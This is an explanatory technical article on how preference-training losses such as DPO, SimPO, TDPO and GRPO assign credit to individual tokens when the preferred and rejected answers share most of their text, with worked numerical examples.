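# Token-level credit assignment when preferred and rejected answers share most of their tokens

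## How does one verdict on a whole answer become an update to every token?

In preference training, a language model learns from prompts with two answers each, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training makes that answer more likely relative to the other. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from the earlier stage of instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good answers. A preference applies to the whole response, whereas imitation corrects the model at each token, the unit in which it reads and writes (usually a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark).

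The verdict covers the whole answer, but the model produces answers one token at a time, and every update works through the probabilities of single tokens. So any training method has to turn one verdict into a separate training signal for each token. This is hardest to do well when the two answers share most of their tokens, because most of the rejected answer then also appears in the preferred one.

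Take the prompt "What is 12 plus 5?" The preferred answer, written y+, is "The sum is 17 in total." The rejected answer, written y−, is "The sum is 18 in total." Real models cut text into tokens in slightly different ways, but seven tokens per answer is a fair approximation:

| Position | y+ | y− | Part of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | The | shared prefix |
| 2 | sum | sum | shared prefix |
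| 3 | is | is | shared prefix |
| 4 | 17 | 18 | differing token |
| 5 | in | in | shared suffix |
| 6 | total | total | shared suffix |
| 7 | . | . | shared suffix |

The three tokens of the shared prefix have the same text before them in both answers, but the three tokens of the shared suffix come after "17" in one answer and "18" in the other. A language model therefore predicts each suffix token from a different context in each answer, even though the correct token is the same.

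### Probabilities and pushes

At each position the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on all the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

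log π(y) = log π(y₁) + log π(y₂ | y₁) + … + log π(y₇ | y₁ … y₆)

Here π is the model, and every term depends on the prompt, which the notation leaves out. As an invented example, suppose the model gives the seven tokens of y+ the probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The token "in" gets a low probability because a full stop would more often follow "The sum is 17". The whole answer then has a probability of about 0.023 and a log-probability of about −3.76.

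Training changes these numbers using gradients. The gradient of a token's log-probability lists, for each of the model's adjustable parameters, how fast the log-probability would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Moving the parameters a small step along the gradient raises the token's log-probability, and moving them the opposite way lowers it.

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, write the push on the logits as a vector with a one at the target token and zeros elsewhere, minus the model's current probabilities. If the target has probability p, its own logit receives 1 − p, and the other logits receive negative amounts that add up to the same size, for a total size of 2(1 − p). A token with probability near 1 therefore gets hardly any push, and one with probability near 0 gets a push of nearly 2. The push then passes back from the logits to the parameters. Every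 position uses the same parameters, so a push on one token also shifts the probabilities of others.

### Credit assignment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. One of its old problems is credit assignment, which means dividing credit for one result among the many decisions that led to it. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) defines it as determining how much actions contribute to outcomes. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the question to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky and list half a dozen later paraphrases of it. They find that researchers agree on the informal idea but not on a mathematical definition of credit.

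For a language model, the actions are tokens and the outcome is the verdict on the finished answer. A person who reads the two sums can see that "17" earned the preference and "18" lost it, but the training data contain only the two strings and the label. Assigning credit is harder when an early phrase makes a later mistake likely, because both arguably share the blame and credit has no agreed definition.

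### What DPO does with the verdict

Preference training used to take two more steps after developers collected comparisons. They trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well with it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both steps with training on a single loss, a number that the model is trained to minimize.

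The loss rests on two ingredients. One is a known result about a model that maximises reward while paying a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model. Such a model gives each answer its reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that everything adds up to one, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

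The other is the Bradley-Terry model of choice, under which the chance that a judge prefers y+ to y− is σ(r(y+) − r(y−)). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between zero and one. The prompt's term is the same for both answers, so it drops out of the difference. DPO takes the negative logarithm of the remaining chance as its loss:

L = −log σ(βm), where m = log [π(y+) / π_ref(y+)] − log [π(y−) / π_ref(y−)]

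The margin m measures how much further the model has moved towards the preferred answer than towards the rejected one. The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. A large β keeps the trained model close to that copy, while a small β lets it move away and over-optimise (Lambert, *Lecture 6*). Dutulescu and colleagues set β to 0.1 for the plain DPO run in their main comparison.

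The gradient takes two lines of calculus. The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u). With u = βm, and with the reference model fixed, the derivative of u with respect to the parameters is β times the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The chain rule multiplies the two:

∇L = −βc · [∇ log π(y+) − ∇ log π(y−)], where c = σ(−βm)

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) use the same compact form for a single pair in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, so the terms in the bracket push the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, both scaled by βc.

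The factor c depends on how well the model already ranks the pair. At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so every margin is zero and c is σ(0) = 1/2, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) also notes. With β at 0.1, a margin of 10 lowers c to about 0.27, and a margin of −10 raises it to about 0.73. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order therefore get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting, the loss can make the language model degenerate.

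But c only tells one pair from another. To see what happens inside an answer, replace each log-probability with its sum over tokens:

∇L = −βc · [Σ ∇ log π(y+ₜ | y+ before t) − Σ ∇ log π(y−ₜ | y− before t)]

Nothing in front of the bracket depends on the position t. In the update, each token of the preferred answer has the coefficient +βc and each token of the rejected answer has −βc. For the sums about 12 and 5, at the first step and with β at 0.1, that comes to plus or minus 0.05. "17" gets +0.05, and so do "The", "total" and the full stop after it. "18" gets −0.05, along with the six blameless tokens around it. (On the shared prefix the two signs cancel.)

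Tokens with the same coefficient can still get different pushes, because the coefficient multiplies a gradient whose size differs from token to token. With the invented probabilities above, and counting only the preferred answer's side of the update, the push on the logits has size 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 at "17" and 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.08 at "in". Although "17" settles the arithmetic, it gets a quarter of the push that "in" gets, because the model assigned "in" a lower probability.

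Every token's log-ratio enters the margin with the same weight. The gradients at the logits still differ, because they depend on how well the model already predicted each token, but a badly predicted token may have had nothing to do with the verdict. Lambert therefore seems too generous in writing that each token's gradient depends on how much the token contributed to the margin, and that this lets the optimizer identify the tokens that matter most. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that the original DPO derivation treats the entire response as one action, but they also derive a token-level reading under which DPO does some credit assignment.

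### What GRPO does with the verdict

Reinforcement learning on groups of answers meets the same problem without any fixed pairs. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the model samples several complete answers to one prompt. Each of these is a rollout. A reward model, or a rule such as a check of the final number, scores every rollout, and the method compares each score with the rest of the group:

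Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

When the reward depends only on the finished answer, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in rollout i the rollout's advantage, Aᵢ.

Suppose the model answers the question about 12 and 5 four times, three times with "The sum is 17 in total." and once with "The sum is 18 in total." A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right rollout has an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. All seven tokens of the wrong rollout receive −1.73, including "The" as well as "18". *Token Hidden Reward* (2025), which uses the same right-or-wrong rewards, notes that the advantage is constant across the tokens of a response. If q is the share of right answers in the group, the formula reduces to √((1 − q)/q) for a right rollout and −√(q/(1 − q))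 for a wrong one. A rare mistake on an easy question therefore gives every token in its rollout a large negative advantage.

The full GRPO objective also multiplies the advantage by the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability at the time of sampling, and clips that ratio to prevent large jumps. If the model makes only one update per batch of samples, the ratio is one and the clipping has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* uses this simplification to write the gradient as a coefficient times the gradient of each token's log-probability. The coefficient is the advantage plus a term from the penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The penalty term varies from token to token, but it depends only on the token's probabilities under the two models, not on whether the token made the answer right or wrong. The paper's appendix also puts DPO into this form, but it divides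 each answer's sum over tokens by the answer's length, which the original DPO loss does not do.

The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens in each rollout and then over the group, so a token in a long rollout counts for less than a token in a short one. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most reinforcement learning libraries now divide by the total number of tokens in the group instead, which removes that difference. Both kinds of averaging give every token within a rollout the same weight, so "18" gets no larger share than the "The" three places before it.

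### Where near-identical answers come from

How much this matters depends on how much wording the paired answers share. In some recent recipes, they probably share little. Lambert reports that Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, learned from preferred answers by a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and rejected answers by one with 0.6 billion. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes two camps in the literature, one that looks for the largest possible gap in quality between the two answers and one that prefers minimal differences.

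The second camp deliberately makes near-identical pairs. The simplest way is to take a good answer, change one fact or number, and label the altered copy as rejected. Yuan and colleagues mention earlier work on preference datasets with small edit distances, where a few changes turn one answer into the other.

Such pairs also arise without planning. In the standard DPO procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, people compare two answers sampled from the same model. When the model puts most of its probability on a few wordings, the two answers will often open the same way and follow the same order. The more concentrated the probability, the more the samples overlap. In GRPO, all the rollouts in a group come from one model by design.

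Answers to reasoning problems overlap in a different way, because a wrong solution is seldom wrong throughout. Dutulescu and colleagues observe that a rejected answer may contain valid facts, correct intermediate calculations and suitable formatting, all of which the preferred answer needs too. Step-DPO, one method they describe, finds the first incorrect step in a solution and pairs a correct and an incorrect continuation of the correct steps before it. Answers can vary even less in tasks with a rigid output format. *TAB-PO* (2026) deals with structured records, where the preferred and rejected outputs can follow the same template and differ only in a few fields.

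In safety training, both answers in a pair may refuse a dangerous request in almost the same words, with one preferred because it is clearer or more polite. Both answers then contain the tokens that express the refusal. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that similarity between the two answers can cause training meant to teach a model to refuse unsafe prompts to instead move probability towards answers with the opposite meaning.

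## Do shared opening tokens receive contradictory signals?

In standard DPO, shared opening tokens do not receive contradictory signals. The preferred answer pushes the probability of each shared token up, and the rejected answer pushes it down by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. A few lines of algebra prove this and also give a rule for the losses where the effects do not cancel.

### The cancellation

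Call P the log-probability that the model gives to the shared prefix. Call S+ and S− the log-probabilities of the rest of each answer, from the differing token onwards, given the prompt and the prefix. Then

log π(y+) = P + S+

log π(y−) = P + S−

P is the same number in both lines. Before the first difference, the two answers have the same token at each position and the same text in front of it, so the model computes the same probability twice. The reference model's log-probabilities split in the same way. Putting all this into the margin gives

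m = [P + S+ − P_ref − S+_ref] − [P + S− − P_ref − S−_ref]

m = [S+ − S+_ref] − [S− − S−_ref]

The prefix has dropped out of the loss. It drops out of the gradient too:

∇L = −βc · [∇P + ∇S+ − ∇P − ∇S−] = −βc · [∇S+ − ∇S−]

The factor c depends only on the margin, so the prefix doesn't affect it either. The cancellation therefore holds at every step of training, however far the model has moved from its reference. It is exact only if both copies of the prefix go through the same computation. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each pass, would make it approximate.

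In the two sums about 12 and 5, the prefix tokens "The", "sum" and "is" had invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. With βc at 0.05, the preferred answer contributes pushes of size 0.05, 0.06 and 0.01 on the logits at these positions, and the rejected answer contributes exactly opposite pushes.

Some of the signal also cancels at the fourth position, where the answers first differ but the text before them is still the same. The push for "17" is a one at "17" minus the model's current probabilities, and the push for "18" is a one at "18" minus the same probabilities. Subtracting one from the other removes the probabilities and leaves +0.05 on the logit of "17", −0.05 on the logit of "18" and nothing on any other token. The absolute values of these changes sum to 0.10, so the decisive token's signal under DPO is five times the 0.02 we get by counting only the preferred answer's side.

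*TAB-PO* gives the same proof for structured records and extends it to pairs in which one answer stops where the other continues, which makes the stopping point the first difference. But identical tokens after the first difference have different contexts, so their gradients don't necessarily cancel.

DPO in effect treats a shared prefix as part of the prompt. If the preferred answer is "The sum is 17 in total." and the rejected one is "The sum is 18 in total.", training on them is the same as moving "The sum is" to the end of the prompt and training on the rest. Step-DPO's pairs already have this form, since they branch after the same correct steps.

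The claim that DPO penalizes every token of the rejected answer is true only of the individual terms in that answer's sum. When both answers begin with exactly the same tokens, the preferred answer's sum contains an equal and opposite term for each of them, so the terms cancel and the net update does not penalize those tokens.

The same misunderstanding has led to at least one unnecessary fix. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) trains on solutions from a search tree, many of which share their first steps. It masks the shared prefix tokens out of the DPO loss to prevent what it calls their adverse effects. The mask changes nothing in standard DPO because the terms it removes already sum to zero. The same is true of conservative DPO, a variant for noisy labels that the paper also uses, because its loss too depends on the two answers only through the margin. The mask would matter in a loss that divides each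 answer's log-probability by its length.

### How the prefix still changes

Prefix probabilities can still change when the direct push on them is zero. The pushes cancel only within a pair, so if another pair in the training data has one answer that starts with "The" and one that starts with "It", that pair will push the probability of "The" up or down. Even training on a single pair can change the probabilities of its own prefix, in two ways.

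The first runs through attention. At each position, a language model computes a vector called a hidden state, and attention lets later positions use the hidden states of earlier ones. The model predicts "17" or "18" from the hidden state at "is", which depends on those at "The" and "sum". When the update makes "17" more likely, its gradient flows back through all these hidden states and changes the parameters that produce them. Training therefore adjusts how the model represents the prefix, in whatever way best separates the two continuations. The loss has no term for how this changes the probability of "sum" after "The".

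The second route is the output matrix, which turns every hidden state into logits. *Unintentional Unalignment* isolates it with a simplified model in which each context's hidden state is a free parameter and contexts share only the output matrix. In this model, the hidden states that predict the prefix tokens receive no gradient from the pair, but the prefix probabilities still change because the output matrix is updated.

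Yuan and colleagues study a similar case, in which only the last linear layer learns and the answers differ only in their final token. Here the movement is easy to calculate. Write hₜ for the hidden state from which the model predicts position t, and pₜ for its probabilities there, and let k be the position of the differing token. For a prefix token that is itself neither "17" nor "18", a small training step gives

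change in log π(yₜ) ∝ ⟨hₜ, hₖ⟩ · [pₜ(18) − pₜ(17)]

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when the two hidden states point the same way. Suppose that at the first position, where "The" has probability 0.5, the model also gives 0.3 to "17", because it sometimes answers with the bare number, and 0.01 to "18". The term in square brackets is then −0.29. If the hidden states at the two positions are at all similar, "The" becomes less likely. Training the model to favour "17" over "18" after "The sum is" has also made it more likely to start its answer with "17".

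Both answers begin with "The", so both lose the same amount of log-probability and the margin does not change. Such side effects can add up over a long prefix. Yuan and colleagues show that a longer prefix makes the sum of these effects more likely to exceed the squared norm of the hidden state at the differing token. They also show that when this happens, the log-probabilities of the two answers can both rise or both fall.

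If the model is unsure of a correct token in the shared prefix, such as "sum" with a probability of 0.4, nothing in the DPO loss raises that probability. *TAB-PO* makes this point about structured records, where an earlier stage of training may leave the model unsure of a field that comes well before the first error in the rejected record.

### Computing the prefix once

The model computes identical values for identical openings, so an implementation can compute them just once. Wang and Hegde (2024) did this for the prompt in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*. Standard implementations process the prompt twice, once in front of each answer. Wang and Hegde put the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer into one sequence, and changed the attention mask so that tokens in the rejected answer cannot attend to the preferred one. They also numbered the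 positions as if each answer came directly after the prompt. The log-probabilities are then the same as when the prompt is processed separately with each answer.

On six preference datasets and eight H100 GPUs, the method processed 1.07 to 1.47 times as many examples per second as a fast standard implementation. The speedup was smallest for short examples. When Wang and Hegde also packed several examples into each training sequence, the method was 1.17 to 1.57 times as fast as an equally packed baseline. To check quality, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model both ways at four batch sizes. The model scored between 7.0 and 7.4 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench with the new format, and between 7.0 and 7.2 with the standard format.

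The "prefix" in their title is the prompt, but the argument carries over to the answers' own shared opening. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, a common part of p tokens followed by two separate parts of c tokens each gives a speedup of

2(p + c) / (p + 2c)

With a 100-token prompt and two 100-token answers, the speedup is 1.33. If the first 60 tokens of the answers are identical and join the common part, p becomes 160, c becomes 40, and the speedup rises to 1.67. The implementation must still send gradients back through the common part. Treating its hidden states as constants would block the gradients that reach it through attention, which would change what the model learns.

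### When the weights differ

The cancellation depends on DPO's uniform weighting of tokens, which *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls the isotropic scaling assumption. Many variants drop it. Suppose a loss multiplies the log-probability of token t by a token weight w+ₜ in the preferred answer and w−ₜ in the rejected one. For a token in the shared prefix, the two gradients are still the same vector, so the update contains

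βc · (w+ₜ − w−ₜ) · ∇ log π(yₜ | y before t)

A prefix token's net coefficient is therefore its weight in y+ minus its weight in y−, times βc. A positive result pushes the token up and a negative one pushes it down. (In GRPO each rollout's advantage already carries its own sign, so on a shared prefix the advantages are added, not subtracted.)

The two answers' gradients on a shared opening token still cancel if the token's weight depends only on the token and what comes before it. For instance, a mask on frequent words removes "The" from both answers or from neither. The gradients usually don't cancel if the weight depends on the rest of the answer. Yuan and colleagues write the gradients of a family of preference losses with one coefficient for the preferred answer and another for the rejected one. When the coefficients differ, the gradient on every shared prefix token is weighted by their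 difference.

*2D-DPO* (2024) goes further and weights each segment of each answer according to a quality score. Good segments count for more in the preferred answer and for less in the rejected one. If a sound opening had a weight of 0.8 in the preferred answer and 0.2 in the rejected one, its net weight would be +0.6. A poor opening would have a negative net weight. This weighting lets the model learn something about the shared opening itself, which standard DPO does not allow.

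### Dividing by length

The commonest source of unequal weights is length normalization. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a loss that drops the reference model and scores each answer by its average log-probability per token. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, write it as

L = −log σ( (β/|y+|) log π(y+) − (β/|y−|) log π(y−) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and γ is a target for the gap between the two scores. The weight of every token in the preferred answer is 1/|y+|, and in the rejected answer 1/|y−|. A prefix token's net weight is therefore 1/|y+| − 1/|y−|.

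Lengthening the rejected answer to "The sum is 18 if you add them up." gives it ten tokens, compared with seven in the preferred answer, "The sum is 17 in total." The second column below gives the weights for this pair before multiplying by the common factor βc, and the third gives them for a pair whose preferred answer is longer.

| Token | y+ has 7 tokens, y− has 10 | y+ has 10 tokens, y− has 7 |
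|---|---|---|
| In the shared prefix | +0.043 | −0.043 |
| Only in the preferred answer | +0.143 | +0.100 |
| Only in the rejected answer | −0.100 | −0.143 |

In the first pair, training pushes up each word of "The sum is" with about three tenths of the weight it gives "17". In the second pair, it would push the same words down. The sign depends only on which answer is longer, not on the quality of the opening.

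These small weights add up over a long prefix. If a preferred answer of 400 tokens and a rejected one of 500 share their first 300, each prefix token has a net weight of 0.0005, a fifth of the 0.0025 on each later token in the preferred answer. The weights total 0.15 for the 300 prefix tokens and 0.25 for the other 100 tokens of the preferred answer, so more than a third of the upward weight in this pair goes to shared text.

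When the two answers are equally long, the shared prefix cancels out of the SimPO loss, as it does in DPO. Fan and colleagues assume equal lengths when they break the SimPO loss down by token, and conclude that tokens common to both answers need little or no separation. That is right for a pair that differs by a one-token substitution, but the assumption leaves out the net gradient that remains on the shared prefix when the answers differ in length.

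Adding or deleting material can systematically push the probability of the shared opening up or down. In *TAB-PO*, some rejected records are correct records with one entry missing, and others have a spurious entry added. The paper also tests an optional version of its loss that divides by total token weight. In that version, a missing entry shortens the rejected record and lowers the probability of the shared opening, while a spurious entry raises it.

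Developers have a good reason to normalize by length. With summed log-ratios, the margin tends to grow with the number of tokens, so it partly measures length. *SimPO* reports that removing the division from its loss made the model's scores for answers strongly correlated with length. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report of a small language model, describes DPO training that still normalizes this way, using the mean log-ratio per token with β at 5. Its loss keeps the reference model, but the reference is fixed and adds nothing to the gradient of the prefix, so the same net weight applies. When near-identical answers differ in length, the push on the prefix is a side effect of correcting length bias.

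### Adding a likelihood term

Other variants add a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, as ordinary imitation would. In the simplest form, the loss becomes L − λ log π(y+), where λ sets the term's strength. Because the rejected side has no matching term to cancel it, every prefix token gets a net upward push with coefficient +λ, or +λ/|y+| if the term is averaged over tokens.

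*TAB-PO* applies this term only to tokens whose current probability is below a threshold, and averages it over those tokens. Its standard settings are a threshold of 0.87, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.5. With the invented probabilities for "The sum is 17 in total.", the tokens "The", "sum", "17" and "in" fall below the threshold. The extra term gives each of these four tokens λ/4, or 0.125. At the first step, when βc is 0.25, "The" and "sum" have a net coefficient of 0.125, where plain DPO would give them zero. The token "is", at 0.9, is above the threshold, so its net coefficient stays at zero. The token "17" gets 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 from the preferred answer's side.

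The extra term fills the gap that cancellation leaves, and it clearly matters to the method. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.25, so that few tokens qualified for the term, the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100) fell by 18.3 points on patient messages and 4.3 points on scientific abstracts. But the term also applies to the differing tokens and everything after them, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from applying it to fewer tokens in the shared prefix.

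### Weights on the rejected side only

Some methods reduce the weight of rejected tokens that seem harmless but leave the weights in the preferred answer unchanged, as Dutulescu and colleagues do by comparing gradients. A shared prefix token then has weight 1 in the preferred answer and w in the rejected one, for a net weight of 1 − w. If w is 0.3, the token gets 70 percent of the gradient it would get from the preferred answer alone. If w is zero, it gets the full gradient, and the method in effect trains the model to imitate the opening.

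Without the weight, an exact shared prefix receives no net penalty, so lowering the weight on the rejected side creates a net reward. This can surprise someone who thinks of the weight as a way to spare shared tokens a penalty. The reward may be welcome when the opening is correct, but the method also reinforces a mistake or empty phrase that opens both answers.

### Holding one side fixed

A subtler imbalance arises in TDPO, a method that Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, developed to control how far training moves a model from its reference. They measure the distance at each position with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they separate. Adding up the divergences along an answer gives D(y). Their first version, TDPO₁, puts the difference between the two answers into the loss:

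L = −log σ( βm − β[D(y−) − D(y+)] )

The divergence at a position compares the two models' full next-token distributions. It depends on the text so far but not on which token comes next. It is therefore the same for "The sum is 17" and "The sum is 18" at the first four positions, so the divergence terms cancel at one more position than the token terms do.

Zeng and colleagues then noticed that the gradient of D(y+) tends to drive the model away from its reference on preferred answers. In TDPO₂ they apply a stop-gradient to that term, which means that training uses its value but treats it as a constant. They also multiply the bracket by a factor α, which they set to 0.5 for most of their experiments. Now only D(y−) has a gradient, and on the shared prefix nothing offsets it. The remaining push on the logits at each prefix position is

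αβc · (π_ref − π)

where π_ref and π are the two models' probabilities for every possible next token.

This moves the prefix's probabilities towards the reference model's, which can mean up or down. At the first step the two models are identical, so the push is zero. Suppose the probability of "The" later falls from 0.5 to 0.4. With β at 0.1 and c still near one half, its logit gets a push of +0.0025, compared with 0.05 for "17" at the differing position. The push therefore only weakly limits the side effects of shared parameters, and it shrinks with c once the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

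*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) reuses the one-sided term for models that describe images. The printed formula adds this term to the loss with a sign that favours distance from the reference model on the rejected answer. Taken literally, this would push the shared prefix away from the reference model, so the sign is probably an error.

The published results don't make clear whether the pull on the prefix helps. Using a 2.8-billion-parameter model, Zeng and colleagues measured an accuracy of 59.4 percent for DPO, 60.1 for TDPO₁ and 67.3 for TDPO₂ on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. But the stop-gradient acts on the whole answer, so the gain may have come entirely from positions after the first difference. *TGDPO* (2025) later trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with both DPO and TDPO and found very similar results on three chat benchmarks.

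## What happens to identical tokens after the answers diverge?

After the first difference, the updates from identical tokens no longer cancel exactly. The model may assign "in total." a different probability after "17" than after "18", and then the upward and downward pushes have different sizes. Both pushes also change the same parameters, so pushing down "in total." after "18" tends to push it down after "17" as well. Over a long suffix, these decreases can add up to more than the preferred answer gains at "17".

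### Gradient entanglement

Yuan and colleagues call the underlying effect gradient entanglement. Write g+ for the gradient of log π(y+) and g− for the gradient of log π(y−). A small DPO step moves the parameters by C(g+ − g−), where C is the learning rate times βc. To a first approximation, any log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with this step:

Δ log π(y+) ≈ C(‖g+‖² − ⟨g+, g−⟩)

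Δ log π(y−) ≈ C(⟨g+, g−⟩ − ‖g−‖²)

The squared norm ‖g+‖² is what the preferred answer would gain if training only pushed it up. The inner product ⟨g+, g−⟩ measures how much the two gradients point in the same direction. It has a minus sign in the first line because the step also goes against g−. If the inner product is large enough, pushing the rejected answer down takes more from the preferred answer than its own push adds.

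| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| The preferred answer rises and the rejected answer falls | ⟨g+, g−⟩ is below both ‖g+‖² and ‖g−‖² |
| Both answers fall | ⟨g+, g−⟩ is above ‖g+‖² but below ‖g−‖² |
| Both answers rise | ⟨g+, g−⟩ is above ‖g−‖² but below ‖g+‖² |

In this approximation, the preferred answer's probability can't fall while the rejected one's rises. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives the change in the margin, C‖g+ − g−‖², which is never negative. The margin therefore grows and the loss improves in all three rows of the table, so you can't tell from either one which row applies.

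The conditions are easier to read as thresholds on cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by both norms and equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. The preferred answer's probability falls when the cosine similarity exceeds ‖g+‖/‖g−‖, and the rejected answer's probability rises when it exceeds ‖g−‖/‖g+‖. At a similarity of 0.85, the preferred answer's probability rises and the rejected answer's falls only if the smaller gradient is at least 85 percent as long as the larger one.

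Yuan and colleagues plotted similarities of that size, roughly 0.8 to 0.9, for two models on TL;DR, a dataset of paired summaries. With the same data and DPO loss, the average log-probabilities of both answers rose overall in Mistral 7B and fell in Llama 3 8B.

In *ChainPrune*, a study of reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed 1,000 preference pairs through DPO training. The probabilities of both answers fell in 75.4 percent of the pairs and rose in 21.2 percent. They moved in opposite directions, as intended, in the remaining 3.4 percent. The solutions in each pair differ by more than one word, and the preferred one is shorter, but the two often contain equivalent intermediate steps. A longer rejected answer probably has a larger gradient because more tokens contribute to it, which would make both probabilities more likely to fall.

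The same analysis covers other losses that depend on a margin. If a loss gives g+ the coefficient d+ and g− the coefficient d−, the preferred answer's probability rises when ⟨g+, g−⟩ is below (d+/d−)‖g+‖². SimPO divides by length, so its ratio d+/d− is |y−|/|y+|. That can help when the lengths are very different, but for a one-token substitution the ratio is 1 and the condition is the same as for DPO. Pan and colleagues found that the probabilities of the two answers still rose or fell together in 85.6 percent of pairs under SimPO.

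High similarity between g+ and g− doesn't by itself show that the preferred answer's probability will fall, especially when the answers share a long prefix. The prefix makes the gradients more similar by adding the same vector to both, but it cancels in both formulas except for the side effects of shared parameters described above.

The calculation also works for a single token. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a pair's update changes one token's log-probability when all tokens share parameters. The token becomes less likely if its gradient has a negative inner product with g+ − g−. The model's confidence in the token does not determine whether it becomes more or less likely. Even a token in the preferred answer can become less likely while the margin grows, because the margin is a sum and gains at other positions can outweigh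 the loss. *TAB-PO* calls such losses preferred-token erosion.

Entanglement is not limited to preference pairs, and Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes a similar effect in GRPO.

### Answers that differ in one middle token

To find out where in the answer the loss occurs, Yuan and colleagues analyse two answers of equal length that differ in one token, with identical text before and after it. They replace the network with a table of logits that has one row for each position, and they let training adjust the entries directly. A push at one position therefore has no effect on any other. Their Theorem 3 gives the change in the preferred answer's log-probability after one small DPO step:

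- Tokens before the difference do not change.
- The differing token becomes more likely.
- Each token after the difference becomes less likely or stays the same.

The more tokens follow the difference, the more the preferred answer loses.

The fall in the probability of identical tokens after the difference depends on the assumption that both contexts update the same logits. The proof subtracts the gradient for "in" after "18" from the gradient for "in" after "17", as if both acted on the same row of the table. If the contexts literally shared a row, "in" would have the same probability after both numbers, and the suffix gradients would cancel just as the prefix gradients do. But the assumption makes sense if each context adds its own fixed amount to the logits and training changes only a part that both contexts share.

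The theorem also assumes that the suffix token is at least as likely after the preferred token as after the rejected one, and that every other token in the vocabulary is no more likely after the preferred token than after the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues take this assumption from Pal and colleagues' work on falling probabilities in DPO.

### The calculation with numbers

Suppose that after "The sum is" the model gives "17" a probability of 0.5 and "18" a probability of 0.3. As shown earlier, the two pushes at this position combine into +1 on the logit of "17" and −1 on the logit of "18", leaving out the common factor βc. The log-probability of "17" rises by 1 − 0.5 for each unit added to its own logit. It also rises by 0.3 for each unit taken from the logit of "18", because the probabilities must add up to one. The total is

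1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8

in units of C. In the main text of the paper, the formula has the two probabilities with opposite signs, which would give 1.2. The derivation in the appendix has the correct signs and gives 0.8.

For a suffix token, take a vocabulary of just two tokens, the correct one and one alternative. Let the correct token have a probability of 0.9 after "17" and 0.6 after "18". The push towards it is the target minus the probabilities:

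after "17": (1, 0) − (0.9, 0.1) = (0.1, −0.1)

after "18": (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.4) = (0.4, −0.4)

DPO adds the first push and subtracts the second, so the shared logits move by (−0.3, 0.3). The net push on the correct token is downward because the model was less sure of it after "18", which made the rejected answer's push four times as large. The effect on the preferred answer is the inner product of this movement with the push after "17":

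0.1 × (−0.3) + (−0.1) × 0.3 = −0.06

A gain of 0.8 at the differing token outweighs 13 such losses, but with 14 suffix tokens the preferred answer as a whole becomes less likely. The same method gives the changes in the rejected answer.

| Part of the answer | Change in log π(y+) | Change in log π(y−) | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prefix | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Differing token | +0.80 | −1.20 | +2.00 |
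| Each suffix token | −0.06 | −0.24 | +0.18 |
| Whole answer with 14 suffix tokens | −0.04 | −4.56 | +4.52 |

In this example, more than half of the growth in the margin comes from the identical suffix tokens, which don't affect whether the sum is right. DPO can enlarge the margin by making "in total." much less likely after "18" and slightly less likely after "17".

The number 14 depends on the invented probabilities and the tiny vocabulary. If the remaining probability is spread over thousands of alternatives, the loss per suffix token is only about 0.03, and it takes 27 tokens to outweigh the gain. If the model is almost certain of the token in both contexts, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98 in the two-token vocabulary, the loss is only 0.0002.

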